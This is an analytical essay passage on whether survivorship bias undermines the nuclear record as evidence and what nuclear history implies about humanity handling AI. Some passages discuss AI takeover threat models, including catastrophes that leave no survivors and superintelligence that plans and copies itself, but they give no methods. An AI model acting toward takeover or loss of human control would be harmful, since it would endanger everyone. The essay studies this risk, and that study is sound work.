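The left side is the chance that the catastrophe happened, given that people are still around. The denominator on the right is the chance that people are still around, either because there was no catastrophe (1 − P) or because there was one and they survived it (PQ).

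Ćirković's example is an enormous volcanic eruption that happens with probability P = 0.5 and that people survive with probability Q = 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets like the Earth, 500 would have the eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also be alive on the 500 planets that had no eruption, so only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9 per cent, would have an eruption in their past. The true chance was 50 per cent, 5.5 times as high. The gap grows as Q falls. If nobody can survive a catastrophe, anyone alive will never find one in their past, whatever P was. For such events, Ćirković and his co-authors recommended "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

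The shadow is much fainter if humanity would probably have survived a nuclear war. With P still at 0.5 but Q at 0.9, the formula gives 47 per cent instead of the true 50. So even if we accept the formula, the nuclear record is badly misleading only if a nuclear war would probably have killed everyone.

### Two effects that cancel

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) goes further in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, arguing that the shadow should not change anyone's estimate, even when Q is small. Thomas accepts the formula but thinks people have drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The formula predicts what survivors will probably find given a known P, whereas survivors know what they found and want to work out P.

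Thomas imagines a man called Jack, who lives after many generations that each faced the same unknown chance of an eruption. Jack knows how often eruptions kill everyone. Suppose nine in ten do, and he finds one eruption in eleven generations. He wants to know whether the chance per generation is one in eleven, the rate in the record, or one in two.

If Jack takes survival for granted, finding so few eruptions favours the higher chance by about 3.9 to one. If the chance of an eruption is one in two, nearly all histories with survivors have very few eruptions, so he should expect a quiet past. This is the anthropic shadow. But his survival is also evidence, and it favours the lower chance by about 280 to one, because life would last eleven generations about 39 per cent of the time at the lower chance and only 0.14 per cent at the higher one. Together, the two favour the lower chance by 280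 divided by 3.9, or about 72 to one. Jack would have got the same answer by ignoring the fact that eruptions can kill and treating the record as eleven coin tosses that came up heads once.

Thomas thinks people who worry about the shadow have considered only one of these two effects. He calls this a form of base-rate neglect, like trusting a medical test without asking how common the disease is.

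The natural objection is that Jack could only have found that the Earthlings survived, so he cannot learn anything from their survival. Thomas answers with the example of Jill, who studies the Earth's history from Mars. She could have discovered that an eruption had wiped out the Earthlings, so she can clearly treat their survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. But Jack knows everything about the eruptions that Jill knows. Thomas argues that two people with the same evidence should reach the same conclusion, even if one of them could not have had different evidence.

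Real survivorship bias depends on how someone chose the sample. In another of Thomas's examples, David looks for ten people aged a hundred who eat a Mediterranean diet, and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. He has learned nothing about the diet, because he would have found ten such people even if it were unhealthy. If he had instead chosen ten young people at random and all of them had reached a hundred, he would have learned a lot.

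*Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford, 2022) makes a similar case with a choice between two guns. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pick one at random, point it at yourself, pull the trigger and live. You must then play again, with either the same gun or the other one. Someone who thinks survival taught them nothing has no reason to prefer either gun. But people who always keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time, while people who always switch have to pull the dangerous gun's trigger once and survive both rounds about one time in 1,000.

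Rose (2024) posted Thomas's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter, Will Howard, proposed a game as a counterexample. He withdrew the objection after simulating the game and finding that ordinary updating on survival gave the best strategy. In the game, a player repeatedly draws a ball from a jar and dies if it is red. Survivors must eventually choose between one more draw and a fixed 10 per cent risk of death. Howard had argued that they would wrongly come to trust the jar, since only players who had seen no red balls would face the choice.

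### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Thomas's argument doesn't settle how people should reason from the fact that they exist. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* (Taylor, 2023) describes the two best-known rules. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if a universe were first drawn at random, weighted by probability, and you were then drawn at random from its observers. Under the self-indication assumption, universes with more observers are also more likely to be drawn, so your existence is already evidence for a large population.

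Both rules have strange consequences. Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is equally likely to be a billion or a trillion, and you learn that you are among the first billion. Self-sampling then makes the smaller total 1,000 times as likely as the larger, because only one in 1,000 people would be that early if the total were a trillion. Self-indication avoids this conclusion, known as the doomsday argument, by first making the trillion 1,000 times as likely, which cancels the shift. But the same reasoning could make a person confident that the universe is crowded without looking at it.

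Lukas Finnveden showed how much the choice of rule can matter, in an online exchange about how well humans handle dangerous technology. He started with even odds that humans are competent or less competent, and made up these chances for how a nuclear age might end:

| | Everyone dies | 5% survive | Everyone survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans are competent | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Humans are less competent | 70% | 20% | 10% |

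He thought extinction was actually much less likely than this. He also assumed that there are many worlds, so every outcome happens somewhere, in these proportions.

Self-sampling also requires a reference class, the group of observers from which you regard yourself as a random draw. Finnveden first used only people alive in the present year. If humans are competent, 70 of every 100 worlds keep their full population and 20 keep a twentieth of it. Together these worlds hold as many people as 71 full worlds, so 70/71 of people, or 98.6 per cent, live where everyone survived. If humans are less competent, the share is 10/11, or 90.9 per cent. Nearly everyone alive sees a clean record in both cases, so seeing one raises the probability that humans are competent only from 50 to about 52 per cent.

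Under self-indication, the competent case starts with odds of 71 to 11, because the numbers of people in the two cases are in that ratio. Multiplying these odds by the shares of 70/71 and 10/11 gives 70 to 10, or a probability of 87.5 per cent for the competent case. Comparing the two chances that everyone survives, without considering selection effects, gives the same result.

The figure of 52 per cent depends on leaving out people who lived earlier. Suppose that for every person who would be alive today without a war, ten others had lived and died before the danger arose. If the reference class includes them, 70 out of every 1,071 observers are alive now in an undamaged world if humans are competent, and 10 out of every 1,011 if humans are less competent. This change in who is counted is enough to raise the probability of competence to about 87 per cent, almost the same as under self-indication.

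Finnveden took this arbitrariness as a reason to distrust any argument that relies on self-sampling. Crisford points out that Bostrom, who helped name the anthropic shadow, had argued in an earlier book that anthropic arguments were scientifically respectable only if their conclusions did not depend much on the reference class. Bostrom rejected the doomsday argument because it failed this test, and Crisford thinks the anthropic shadow fails it too.

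Taylor shows that self-sampling does not produce a shadow by itself. She imagines a universe with only one inhabited world, where the chance that a cold war causes extinction is either 99 or 10 per cent. A billion people live before it and, if humanity survives, another billion live after it. For someone living afterwards, both rules favour the lower risk by 90 to one, which is just the ratio of the two chances of survival, 90 per cent and 1 per cent.

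There can still be a small shadow if there are several inhabited planets. In the discussion of Thomas's paper, Finnveden considered a case with two planets, where the risk of catastrophe on each was equally likely to be 50 or 10 per cent. Survival lowered the probability of the higher risk to about 36 per cent under self-indication and 39 per cent under self-sampling. He concluded that shadows "of any significant size" are probably not real. A large shadow would require counting only people at the same stage of their civilisation's history, and another commenter, Trammell, knew of nobody who had argued for that choice.

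### What survivors of a nuclear war would see

Another argument for trusting the nuclear record works even if we count only people alive now. Most nuclear wars would leave many survivors who knew that a war had happened. Taylor credits Michael Vassar with the point that if such wars were likely, a randomly chosen observer would probably find one in the past.

Carl Robichaud estimated that a war between the United States and the Soviet Union would have killed 300 to 500 million people, as his host recalled on the podcast Clearer Thinking. That is around a tenth of the world's population in the later Cold War. Famine could have made the toll far higher, and Kaufman (2013), in *Anthropic Arguments and MAD*, assumed billions of deaths. Even so, he noted, the bias depends only on how today's population compares with what it would have been after a war. The closer the two populations are in size,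 the more people can learn from the absence of war.

To work out the size of the bias, suppose the Cold War was equally likely to have been dangerous, with a 90 per cent chance of nuclear war, or fairly safe, with a 10 per cent chance. Suppose also that there are many worlds. The table shows how probable the safer version becomes once people see that no war happened.

| Population now if there had been a war, compared with no war | Self-sampling, counting only people alive now | Self-indication |
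|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 90% |
| 50% | 84% | 90% |
| 5% | 59% | 90% |
| Nobody | 50% | 90% |

Survivor selection hardly matters if a nuclear war would have left half as many people alive today as there are. It becomes a serious problem only if a war would have left very few.

*Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the opposite view. It argues that if there are many worlds, people who reflect on the past are more likely to live in one without a nuclear catastrophe, and that the same holds for any historic threat that would have left a much smaller population. The post is right about the direction of the bias, but the table shows that the bias can be small. Counting only people who think about such puzzles would enlarge it, since a war would have destroyed many universities, but that reference class is even more arbitrary than people alive now.

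Selection does not reconcile Julia Galef's estimates of a 25 per cent chance of war in separate near misses with a record free of nuclear war. Ten independent near misses at 25 per cent each would have led to war in about 94 per cent of worlds. If those wars left half as many people alive today, about 89 per cent of the people now living across all these worlds would be looking back on one, so a clean record would still be surprising.

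Smaller disasters provide evidence almost free of this bias. An accidental nuclear explosion, or a nuclear war in which two states destroyed a few of each other's cities, would have left nearly everyone alive to record it. No such event has happened since 1945, and this bias cannot explain why.

### Sandberg's estimate

In the same online exchange, Finnveden mentioned that Sandberg had found the selection effect changed the estimated risk of nuclear war by less than a factor of two, but did not think anyone had written the argument up. The argument comes from the interview by Wiblin and Harris, where Sandberg described two calculations.

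In the simpler one he ignored selection and applied the reasoning behind Laplace's rule to 70 years of peace. He reported a yearly risk of 0.1 to 1 per cent, depending on whether one takes the mean or the median. But this method gives a mean of about 1.4 per cent and a median of about 1 per cent, so his range is somewhat low.

To measure the selection effect, Sandberg used a Markov chain, a model in which a system moves between states with set probabilities. One state was a war that nobody survives. If near misses often led to that state, most histories with many near misses would have ended in it, and survivors would find few near misses in their past. The effect should be strongest when arsenals are largest, because a war is then most likely to kill everyone. Sandberg compared the dates of known near misses with the number of warheads and found roughly the opposite pattern, with many near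 misses at the height of the Cold War. When Wiblin asked how much higher the risk was after allowing for selection, Sandberg answered "probably not even twice as high".

Finnveden reported the figure correctly, but it was an offhand judgement in an interview. Sandberg called the near-miss evidence "a very weak update" and thought people were very likely to make mistakes in arguments of this kind. Larger arsenals also involve more flights, alerts and sensors, so more can go wrong, and this could hide a moderate selection effect. The list of near misses is unreliable too, because governments have kept some secret and writers have exaggerated others. A better reason to think the selection effect is small is that many people would probably survive a nuclear war.

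### Hazards that leave nobody

Survivorship bias therefore only slightly weakens the nuclear record as evidence, unless the feared war would have killed almost everyone. People who believe a full-scale war would have caused extinction have more reason to distrust the record, but only as evidence about the risk of that kind of war.

The problem is worse for a hazard that leaves no survivors, as some forms of AI takeover might. No observer could find such an event in their past, so Vassar's argument does not apply. Anyone who counts only the people now alive, across many worlds, would learn nothing from having survived. Treating survival as evidence requires rejecting that way of reasoning, as Thomas, Crisford and Taylor do. Their arguments are strong, but Thomas acknowledges that philosophers still dispute some of the assumptions behind his. A takeover that left people alive but powerless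 would not raise this difficulty, because they could see what had happened.

Even if Thomas is right that survivors may treat a clean record like any other evidence, a short record is still weak evidence. If an AI catastrophe had a 5 per cent chance of happening each year, humanity would still have about a 77 per cent chance of getting through the first five years without one.

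## The disagreement over human competence among people worried about AI

Even if survivors can treat 77 years without nuclear war as ordinary evidence, they still have to decide what it shows. People who take the risk from AI seriously have argued about this since at least 2013. They mostly accept the same history, but some think leaders were competent when it mattered, while others think they were reckless and lucky.

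### Muehlhauser's question

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied the dangers of very capable AI. In *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013), he asked whether the world could trust its most powerful decision-makers to manage human-level AI without the special efforts that people like Yudkowsky thought necessary.

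Muehlhauser set out a case for trusting elites, though he did not endorse it, and he credited its structure to Carl Shulman. The argument is that elites will probably see AI coming, because progress is mostly gradual and benchmarks make it visible, and that if they do, they will probably take safety measures. If they take those measures, things will go well, partly because early AI systems can help solve the remaining safety problems. Muehlhauser doubted every step. He thought that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, and that their measures would probably fall short. He also saw more than a 10 per cent chance that AI would arrive without visible signals.

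That last doubt no longer applies. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes AI executives openly warning about a race they cannot safely slow on their own. The other two doubts are about how people respond to a danger they can see, and nuclear history is relevant to both.

In *Elites and AI*, a follow-up that June, Muehlhauser answered his own question with "probably not" and collected other people's opinions. The optimists included Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell. He had been surprised by people's ability to avert bad outcomes, such as the fact that states had used only two nuclear weapons although more than 10,000 existed. He also thought that powerful people were becoming more rational, and that even leaders who cared nothing for the distant future would want to prevent a catastrophe in their own lifetimes. He expected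 leaders to do about as well as human limitations allow, which could still leave a high risk if the problem is hard enough.

The Stanford philosopher Ken Taylor drew the opposite lesson. He argued that nuclear technology had emerged during a war, when people were unlikely to use it well, and he expected AI to emerge in similarly chaotic conditions. Anna Salamon, then at MIRI, replied that somebody would have benefited if Germany had built the bomb first, whereas nobody benefits if AI escapes control and kills everyone. The economist James Miller was less reassured by this. He compared a company developing such an AI to a gambler betting on a horse when the world will end if that horse loses. The gambler can bet everything, because the lost money won't matter if the world ends.

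Three months later, Sinick sounded more pessimistic. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) reports that he looked briefly at how leaders had handled earlier dangers and found many poor decisions in the Cuban missile crisis. He concluded that even if the chance of all-out nuclear war had been only about 1 per cent, the leaders' conduct was evidence against elites handling AI well. A 1 per cent chance of a war that kills 300 million people amounts to three million deaths on average, and the leaders could have been among the dead. MIRI warned that this was a guess from a shallow investigation. Sinick had been encouraged by the outcome of the nuclear age but discouraged by a closer look at its decisions, and the later argument was between people who emphasised the outcome and people who emphasised the decisions.

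### Gwern's parable

In *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen (2014) told a story apparently set seventy years in the future. A Western country called Nacirema develops a powerful technology and hurriedly uses a prototype in a poor foreign country, where it kills hundreds of thousands of people within days. Nobody can doubt the danger after that. Experts think a hostile rival in the East will need at least a decade to copy the technology, so there is time to act. A world-famous scientist proposes giving the rival an ultimatum to accept inspections or face destruction. Politicians reject this plan and adopt no better one, and the rival catches up in half the expected time.

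Nacirema is "American" spelled backwards, the technology is nuclear fission, and the scientist is the mathematician John von Neumann. In the discussion that followed, Branwen argued that nuclear weapons had been an easy test because the physics was well established, prominent specialists agreed about the danger, and the destruction of two cities had demonstrated it. He expected AI to be harder to understand, more useful to civilians, and less likely to give a clear sign of danger in time. Since leaders had failed the easier test, he thought they would probably fail with AI too.

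Several readers answered that the leaders had been right to reject the ultimatum. To enforce it, the United States would have needed inspectors in every relevant laboratory in the world and the will to destroy any challenger, for as long as nuclear weapons remained dangerous. One reader wrote that if inertia kept politicians from trying this, that was an argument for inertia. Branwen objected that winning the lottery does not show that buying the ticket was wise. He is right that survival does not prove the choice was sound, but he still needed to show that the ultimatum would have been less dangerous than the Cold War. The ultimatum might well have started the war it was meant to prevent, at a time when the United States had few bombs.

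The history in the parable is also doubtful. Another reader pointed out that, according to William Poundstone's book *Prisoner's Dilemma*, von Neumann favoured a surprise attack, while Bertrand Russell proposed an ultimatum to create a world government. The reader looked for any prominent person who wanted to use nuclear threats only to stop others from building fission bombs, and found nobody. American politicians may never have considered the plan they reject in the parable.

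Others thought Branwen was too grim in saying that leaders had done nothing meaningful, and cited nonproliferation efforts and the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons. The slow spread of nuclear weapons supports their view. Another critic objected that AI is nothing like nuclear technology, because anyone can copy software. If so, AI is harder to control, which makes Branwen's conclusion more likely.

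AI may be an easier test than nuclear weapons in one respect. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building the weapon whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither had it. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a more recent post, argues that nuclear arms races are prisoner's dilemmas and the AI race is not. Salamon's remark about profit suggests a reason, since a country gains nothing by being first to build a system that destroys it. But this deters leaders only if they believe the system would destroy their country, and Miller's gambler shows how they might build it anyway.

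Branwen's argument also depends on what counts as passing. He thought leaders had failed because they let an arms race begin. Someone who cares mainly about whether it led to war could say the leaders have passed so far.

### Judging by conduct and judging by outcomes

In *How good is humanity at coordination?* (2020), Buck Shlegeris described this disagreement as a split between two camps in the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on existential risk. One camp, which he leaned towards, looks at how humans have managed nuclear weapons, sees many near misses and wildly risky systems, and concludes that humans probably cannot handle extremely dangerous technology. The other camp concludes that humans handle dangerous technology well, because it judges by the outcome, and no nuclear weapon has gone off in war or by accident since 1945, which is the best possible result.

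Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, reported that people in the first camp tended to put existential risk from AI at 40 to 80 per cent, and those in the second at 1 to 10 per cent. He thought the two camps were about equally common among people working on existential risk. These figures date from July 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, so they don't show what the same people believe now. Neither reading of nuclear history implies a particular number, since a person can think, as Karnofsky did, that luck could be enough even if people handle AI badly.

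Much of the evidence about conduct came from *The Doomsday Machine*, a memoir by the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg. According to *The Doomsday Machine by Daniel Ellsberg*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, early American plans for general war involved bombing every city in Russia and China, and planners expected this to kill about a fifth of the world's population. Ellsberg also found that President Eisenhower had let the American commander in the Pacific start the war plan on his own initiative, and that the commander had passed that authority to subordinates.

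Shlegeris wrote his post largely as a dialogue, and the optimist in it distrusts such stories. He says Ellsberg was an activist who greatly exaggerated the dangers of nuclear winter. Even if Ellsberg did exaggerate the consequences, that does not change what the war plans contained. A commenter, Donald Hobson, made a better argument. He said some of the apparent recklessness was for show, because deterrence rewards a government for looking ready to fire at any moment, even if it has no wish to. This cannot explain the "dead hand", a Soviet system for ordering retaliation after an attack had killed the leadership, because the Soviet Union kept it secret during the Cold War and so could not have used it to deter anyone.

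### The bets of 1945

The optimist in the dialogue asks what the two of them could have bet on in 1945. Some questions had unambiguous answers, such as how many nuclear weapons would be fired in anger over the next fifty years and how many people they would kill. The answer to both was zero, and Shlegeris admits he would have lost those bets. But he thinks he would have won most bets about how people would behave, such as whether anyone would build a doomsday machine or whether governments would take specific precautions against accidental war.

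He also argued that the size of each mistake matters. He might have put the chance of no nuclear use at 30 per cent, and events with a 30 per cent chance happen often. He suspected that optimists would have put the chance of many reckless acts at only 5 per cent, where he would have said 30.

One can score such bets by comparing the probabilities that the two people gave to each outcome that occurred. Suppose the optimist gave no nuclear use a 90 per cent chance and the pessimist gave it 30 per cent. The peaceful outcome then favours the optimist by three to one. If the optimist gave each reckless act a 5 per cent chance and the pessimist gave it 30 per cent, every such act that happened favours the pessimist by six to one, so a single one outweighs the absence of nuclear war. Every reckless act that did not happen favours the optimist by 95 to 70, or about 1.36 to one. The table shows how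 ten separate bets on conduct would have turned out.

| Reckless acts that happened, out of ten | Who predicted better |
|---|---|
| None | Optimist, by 21 to 1 |
| One | Optimist, by 2.6 to 1 |
| Two | Pessimist, by 3.1 to 1 |
| Three | Pessimist, by 25 to 1 |

The winner therefore depends on who chooses the ten bets. A doomsday machine is more memorable than the dangerous weapons that governments considered and dropped. David Manheim objected in a later comment that governments had agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and limits on long-range missiles, set up international inspections, and got Libya, South Africa and several former Soviet republics to give up nuclear weapons or programmes. Someone who bet against such progress every year would have won in many years and lost in others. The bets are also not independent, because one reckless government can account for several lost bets,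 so ratios like 25 to one are too high.

People who saw from the inside how governments handled nuclear weapons may have made the opposite mistake. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Zvi Mowshowitz repeats a well-known story that employees of RAND, the think tank that worked on American nuclear strategy, did not save for retirement because they did not expect to live long enough. If the story is true, they were wrong about the outcome despite knowing a great deal about how the weapons were handled. In *You will be OK*, Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, advises young readers worried about AI to live as if things will turn out well, since most people in the Cold War could do nothing about the risk of nuclear war. His advice is about how to live with a danger, and it would be sensible even if the danger were large.

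The optimist insists that only the bet on nuclear use concerns what people care about. But the chance of a catastrophe depends both on how often people act recklessly and on how often reckless acts end in disaster, and a pessimist can be right about the first and badly wrong about the second. The bets on conduct concern only the first, while the bet on nuclear use combines the two.

### Shah's unknown filter

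Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, largely agreed with the optimist in Shlegeris's dialogue. He argued that the lack of really bad failures so far implies "some filter" that makes them unlikely, even though nobody knows what it is. Shah thinks there may be a reason why past accidents could not have been far worse, even if a pessimist doesn't see one.

This is a legitimate way to reason, since people can have good evidence that a medicine works before they know how. But the evidence for a strong filter is modest, because the years without nuclear war barely distinguish a very low yearly risk from one of 1 per cent. It is also hard to know whether an unidentified filter would work for a new technology. It may protect people from AI too if it is leaders' fear of dying, but it may not if it is the fact that a bomb sits in its silo until somebody fires it.

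A commenter called Vaniver suspected that survivor selection explained part of the clean record. Shah replied that the bias is small for disasters that leave most people alive, and that no human-made danger had killed even 10 per cent of humanity. He thought the strongest example against his view was the Second World War, which killed about 2 per cent.

Shah put the risk from AI at around 10 per cent, and guessed that he might be at 30 per cent if he accepted the pessimists' model, in which coordination is hard and the lack of accidents was luck. That would multiply his odds of catastrophe by nearly four. To reach 60 per cent, the middle of the pessimists' range, he would have to multiply them by another three and a half. On these rough numbers, only about half the gap between Shah and a typical pessimist came from their views of human competence. The rest presumably came from their views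 of how hard it would be to make AI safe.

In another comment he asked how strong the pessimists' evidence would have to be. Knowing nothing else, he might give a 0.1 per cent chance that an accident with some particular powerful technology will cause human extinction. Raising that to 10 per cent takes evidence that favours catastrophe by about 100 to one, while 50 per cent takes about 1,000 to one and 90 per cent about 9,000 to one. When people gave him single examples of things going wrong, he was tempted to ask where they thought his 10 per cent had come from. His point is good against anyone who starts from the same low figure. A pessimist who thinks that building something more intelligent than humans is far more dangerous than an average powerful technology starts higher, and needs less evidence to reach 50 per cent.

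### Whether care grows with the stakes

The optimist in the dialogue dismisses the poor response to climate change because climate change will make the world only a few per cent worse off, and expects people to do better when the stakes are very high. Shlegeris saw no sign that people had done noticeably better with nuclear weapons. Vaniver compared people, as the pessimist sees them, to a toddler who cannot tell what is dangerous, so the harm depends on what happens to be in the room. In the optimist's picture, people neglect small fires because putting them all out would take too much effort, but they would deal with a large one.

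Another commenter, Dagon, thought the post had misidentified the problem. Dagon argued that humans are very good at coordination, since thousands of strangers cooperate to make a pencil, but bad at matching their concern to the size of a risk. Vaniver answered that people can fully understand a danger and still allow it if a few get the benefits while everyone shares the harm.

Climate change is a weak test of the optimist's claim because most of the harm falls on poor people far from power, as MIRI noted. The 2008 financial crisis is a somewhat better test because it hurt many powerful people. Sinick found that they had failed to prevent it because they were overconfident, neglected unlikely disasters and tended to assume that somebody else was responsible. The nuclear record is the best test of the three, and its results are mixed. Kennedy and Khrushchev held back on the most dangerous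 day of the Cuban crisis, when each could see what a mistake would lead to. But they had created that danger over the preceding months, and the air force kept flying hydrogen bombs over land for seven years after Goldsboro. Leaders seem to have grown much more careful when they could see a disaster immediately ahead than when the danger was large but remote.

Shah limited his claim mainly to accidents, reasoning that everybody wants to prevent an accident, while some people may want a conflict. This distinction helps his case because an AI takeover would be an accident from the developers' point of view. But the distinction doesn't always hold. The nuclear powers accepted a higher risk of accidental war to gain an advantage over an enemy, and AI developers can cut corners for a similar reason.

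Evidence from AI itself is now available. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. Axios reports that lab leaders were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. Their concern has clearly grown, but they were asking other people to act on it. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that they need to rely on others. She notes that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say AI poses a huge risk, and asks what would stop them from agreeing to pause together and getting others to cooperate. If an agreement is as feasible as she suggests, their failure to reach one is stronger evidence against their competence than it would be if the obstacles were overwhelming.

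Some optimists now also point to how governments, developers and voters are responding to AI. *Have we already lost?*, a 2026 post, notes that government AI safety institutes and the safety teams at leading developers still exist, and that many have grown. It also finds that voters in both American parties are willing to slow dangerous AI, although they worry mainly about jobs and electricity. Advanced AI still has no record comparable to the seventy-five years of outcomes that nuclear optimists could cite in 2020.

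### What would change each side's mind

Shah said it would count against his view if covid had escaped from a laboratory, because the filter would then be much weaker than he had supposed. The origin of covid is still in dispute. Shlegeris did not see why a laboratory escape would matter so much, since by his account accidents in state bioweapons programmes had already killed thousands of people and international regulation had failed to control them. In a survey Shah looked at, experts on what the pandemic meant for biological risk were somewhat more pessimistic than his model predicted and more optimistic than Shlegeris's model predicted. Shah counted this as some evidence against his view.

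However, he set a very high bar for failure. When a commenter brought up the 2001 anthrax attacks, Shah explained that "very bad" meant that a significant fraction of humanity had died, or something comparable. Read strictly, that would exclude a nuclear explosion that destroyed one city. An optimist who waits for a failure that large will learn about a danger like AI takeover too late to act, so smaller failures need to count as evidence against optimism too, as a laboratory origin for covid would have.

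Shlegeris named no comparable observation, but a natural candidate is a government that gives up a dangerous advantage before a disaster forces it to. The computer scientist Bill Joy, whom Muehlhauser quotes in *Elites and AI*, considered America's unilateral abandonment of biological weapons a shining example. The United States had recognised that such weapons were hard to create but would then be easy for others to copy. Pessimists should count this as evidence against their view, and may then count as evidence for it the large secret programme that the Soviet Union ran after signing the treaty against such weapons. Pessimists who dismiss every treaty as inadequate and every safety team as public relations make their view impossible to refute.

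A commenter called ryan_b made a different prediction from either camp. He thought that people are good at forming groups to solve a problem, but that each group's ability to coordinate decays over time. In 2020 he saw this decay in cheating scandals among American nuclear missile crews and in withdrawals from arms control agreements. The expiry of New START in 2026 fits his prediction. If he is right, the danger could be growing despite a good record so far.

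### Which record carries over to a new technology

Suppose a man who has driven too fast on empty country roads for twenty years without a crash moves to a crowded city. His habit of speeding predicts his future there better than his clean record does, because he will still speed but the roads will no longer be empty. Likewise, how people handled nuclear weapons should be a better guide to how AI will turn out than the fact that the near misses did not end in nuclear war, to the extent that the same kinds of people and organisations are in charge.

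Conduct is harder to measure than the number of nuclear wars, though, because a judgement about recklessness depends on memoirs, secret files and the writer's choice of stories. Knowing the outcome also influences the judgement, as Dillon and Tinsley's experiments with near misses showed. The most dependable evidence of conduct is a pattern that recurs in documented decisions, such as governments' habit of fixing frightening faults quickly while keeping a risky strategy they value.

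Two people can agree about that habit and still disagree about AI. Suppose that people take one serious gamble a year with each technology, and that a gamble ends in catastrophe one time in 1,000 with nuclear weapons but one time in 20 with AI. Over twenty years, the chance of catastrophe is about 2 per cent with nuclear weapons and 64 per cent with AI, even though people behave the same way with both. The first figure lies within the optimists' range for AI in 2020 and the second within the pessimists'.

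## Which safeguards of the nuclear age carry over to AI

A precedent supports a forecast only if the causes of the earlier outcome are also present in the new case. If a town's sea wall has held for a century, residents can be fairly calm about the next storm, but the wall won't protect them from an earthquake.

Historians disagree about what prevented nuclear war, so a comparison with AI has to consider the possible causes. These include leaders' shared fear of a disaster they understood, the small number of governments able to start one, and the fact that a bomb does nothing until somebody uses it. People also had some time and some sensors to check an alarm, a person could refuse at the last step, and nobody stood to make money from using the weapons. The nuclear record is a weaker guide to AI the more its outcome depended on causes that AI lacks.

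Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares list ten reasons to expect more trouble from superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task) than from nuclear weapons in *Won’t AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, a page that accompanies their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nuclear weapons are not smarter than people and do not copy themselves, improve themselves, or plan. They are hard to manufacture, no venture-backed company is increasing the world's stockpile tenfold every year, and engineers can calculate roughly a bomb's power before they build it. Nearly everyone agrees that the weapons kill people, and world leaders work to avoid a war that could kill their own families. A nuclear war would also probably leave survivors to rebuild, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity gets only one attempt at superintelligence.

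Several of these differences remove a factor that may have helped humanity survive nuclear weapons. Others make a failure worse without making it more likely. For example, if a disaster left no survivors, no one could learn from it.

### Uses that need no close likeness

People compare AI with nuclear weapons for purposes other than forecasting. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. They cover the early years of the bomb, international security, treaties and international bodies, and domestic safety rules. They often describe how AI differs from nuclear weapons: it is software and hard to inspect, it is advancing unusually fast, private companies lead its development, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger.

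Hatz found that comparing AI to nuclear weapons can still be useful in three ways. One is that nuclear strategy supplies concepts, such as deterrence and stability, that help people describe a rivalry precisely even where AI works differently. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) relies on nuclear arms control partly for this reason, though it acknowledges that no historical analogy fits AI perfectly.

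Nuclear history also offers warnings for AI. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. According to one work Hatz reviewed, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and AI proposals that lock in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals. In another of the works, Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its extreme secrecy. He infers that a leading AI developer should not put off safety work until the last moment, because rivals will be too close behind to leave time for it.

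The third use is to widen the range of policies people will consider. Serious officials once discussed handing the bomb to an international authority, so a similar proposal for AI is harder to dismiss as absurd.

Hatz selected works that drew on nuclear history and made recommendations about AI, so the review shows how scholars use the analogy, not how often its lessons are right. Its main finding, that a nuclear policy can be instructive because it would fail with AI, still seems correct. That finding helps people who design policy, but a prediction that humanity will survive AI because it survived the bomb still depends on the two cases being alike in the ways that mattered for survival.

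### Fear of a disaster that leaders understood

By the time of the Cuban missile crisis, the world had known for seventeen years what a nuclear bomb does to a city. Kennedy and Khrushchev could picture the result of a mistake, and each knew it might kill him.

After Hiroshima, no physicist could doubt that an atomic bomb would work. AI, by contrast, has not yet caused mass deaths, as Klyman and Piliero point out in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024), and specialists disagree about whether it will. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

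The form of the danger is also unclear. *Today's AI Threat*, an article from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, argues that harm from AI would look less like a sudden nuclear attack than like nuclear winter, the uncertain chain of effects that would follow as smoke from burning cities cooled the climate. If so, there may be no moment when a leader knows that the next order is the fatal one. Kennedy was at his most careful in such moments.

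Concern about AI is spreading, but people don't yet agree on what to be afraid of. According to The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), more than 1,300 people working at leading AI companies and elsewhere in the industry signed a letter in July asking the American government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI. The Chinese president, Xi Jinping, has warned of a "loss of control", which some listeners took to mean humanity losing control of AI.

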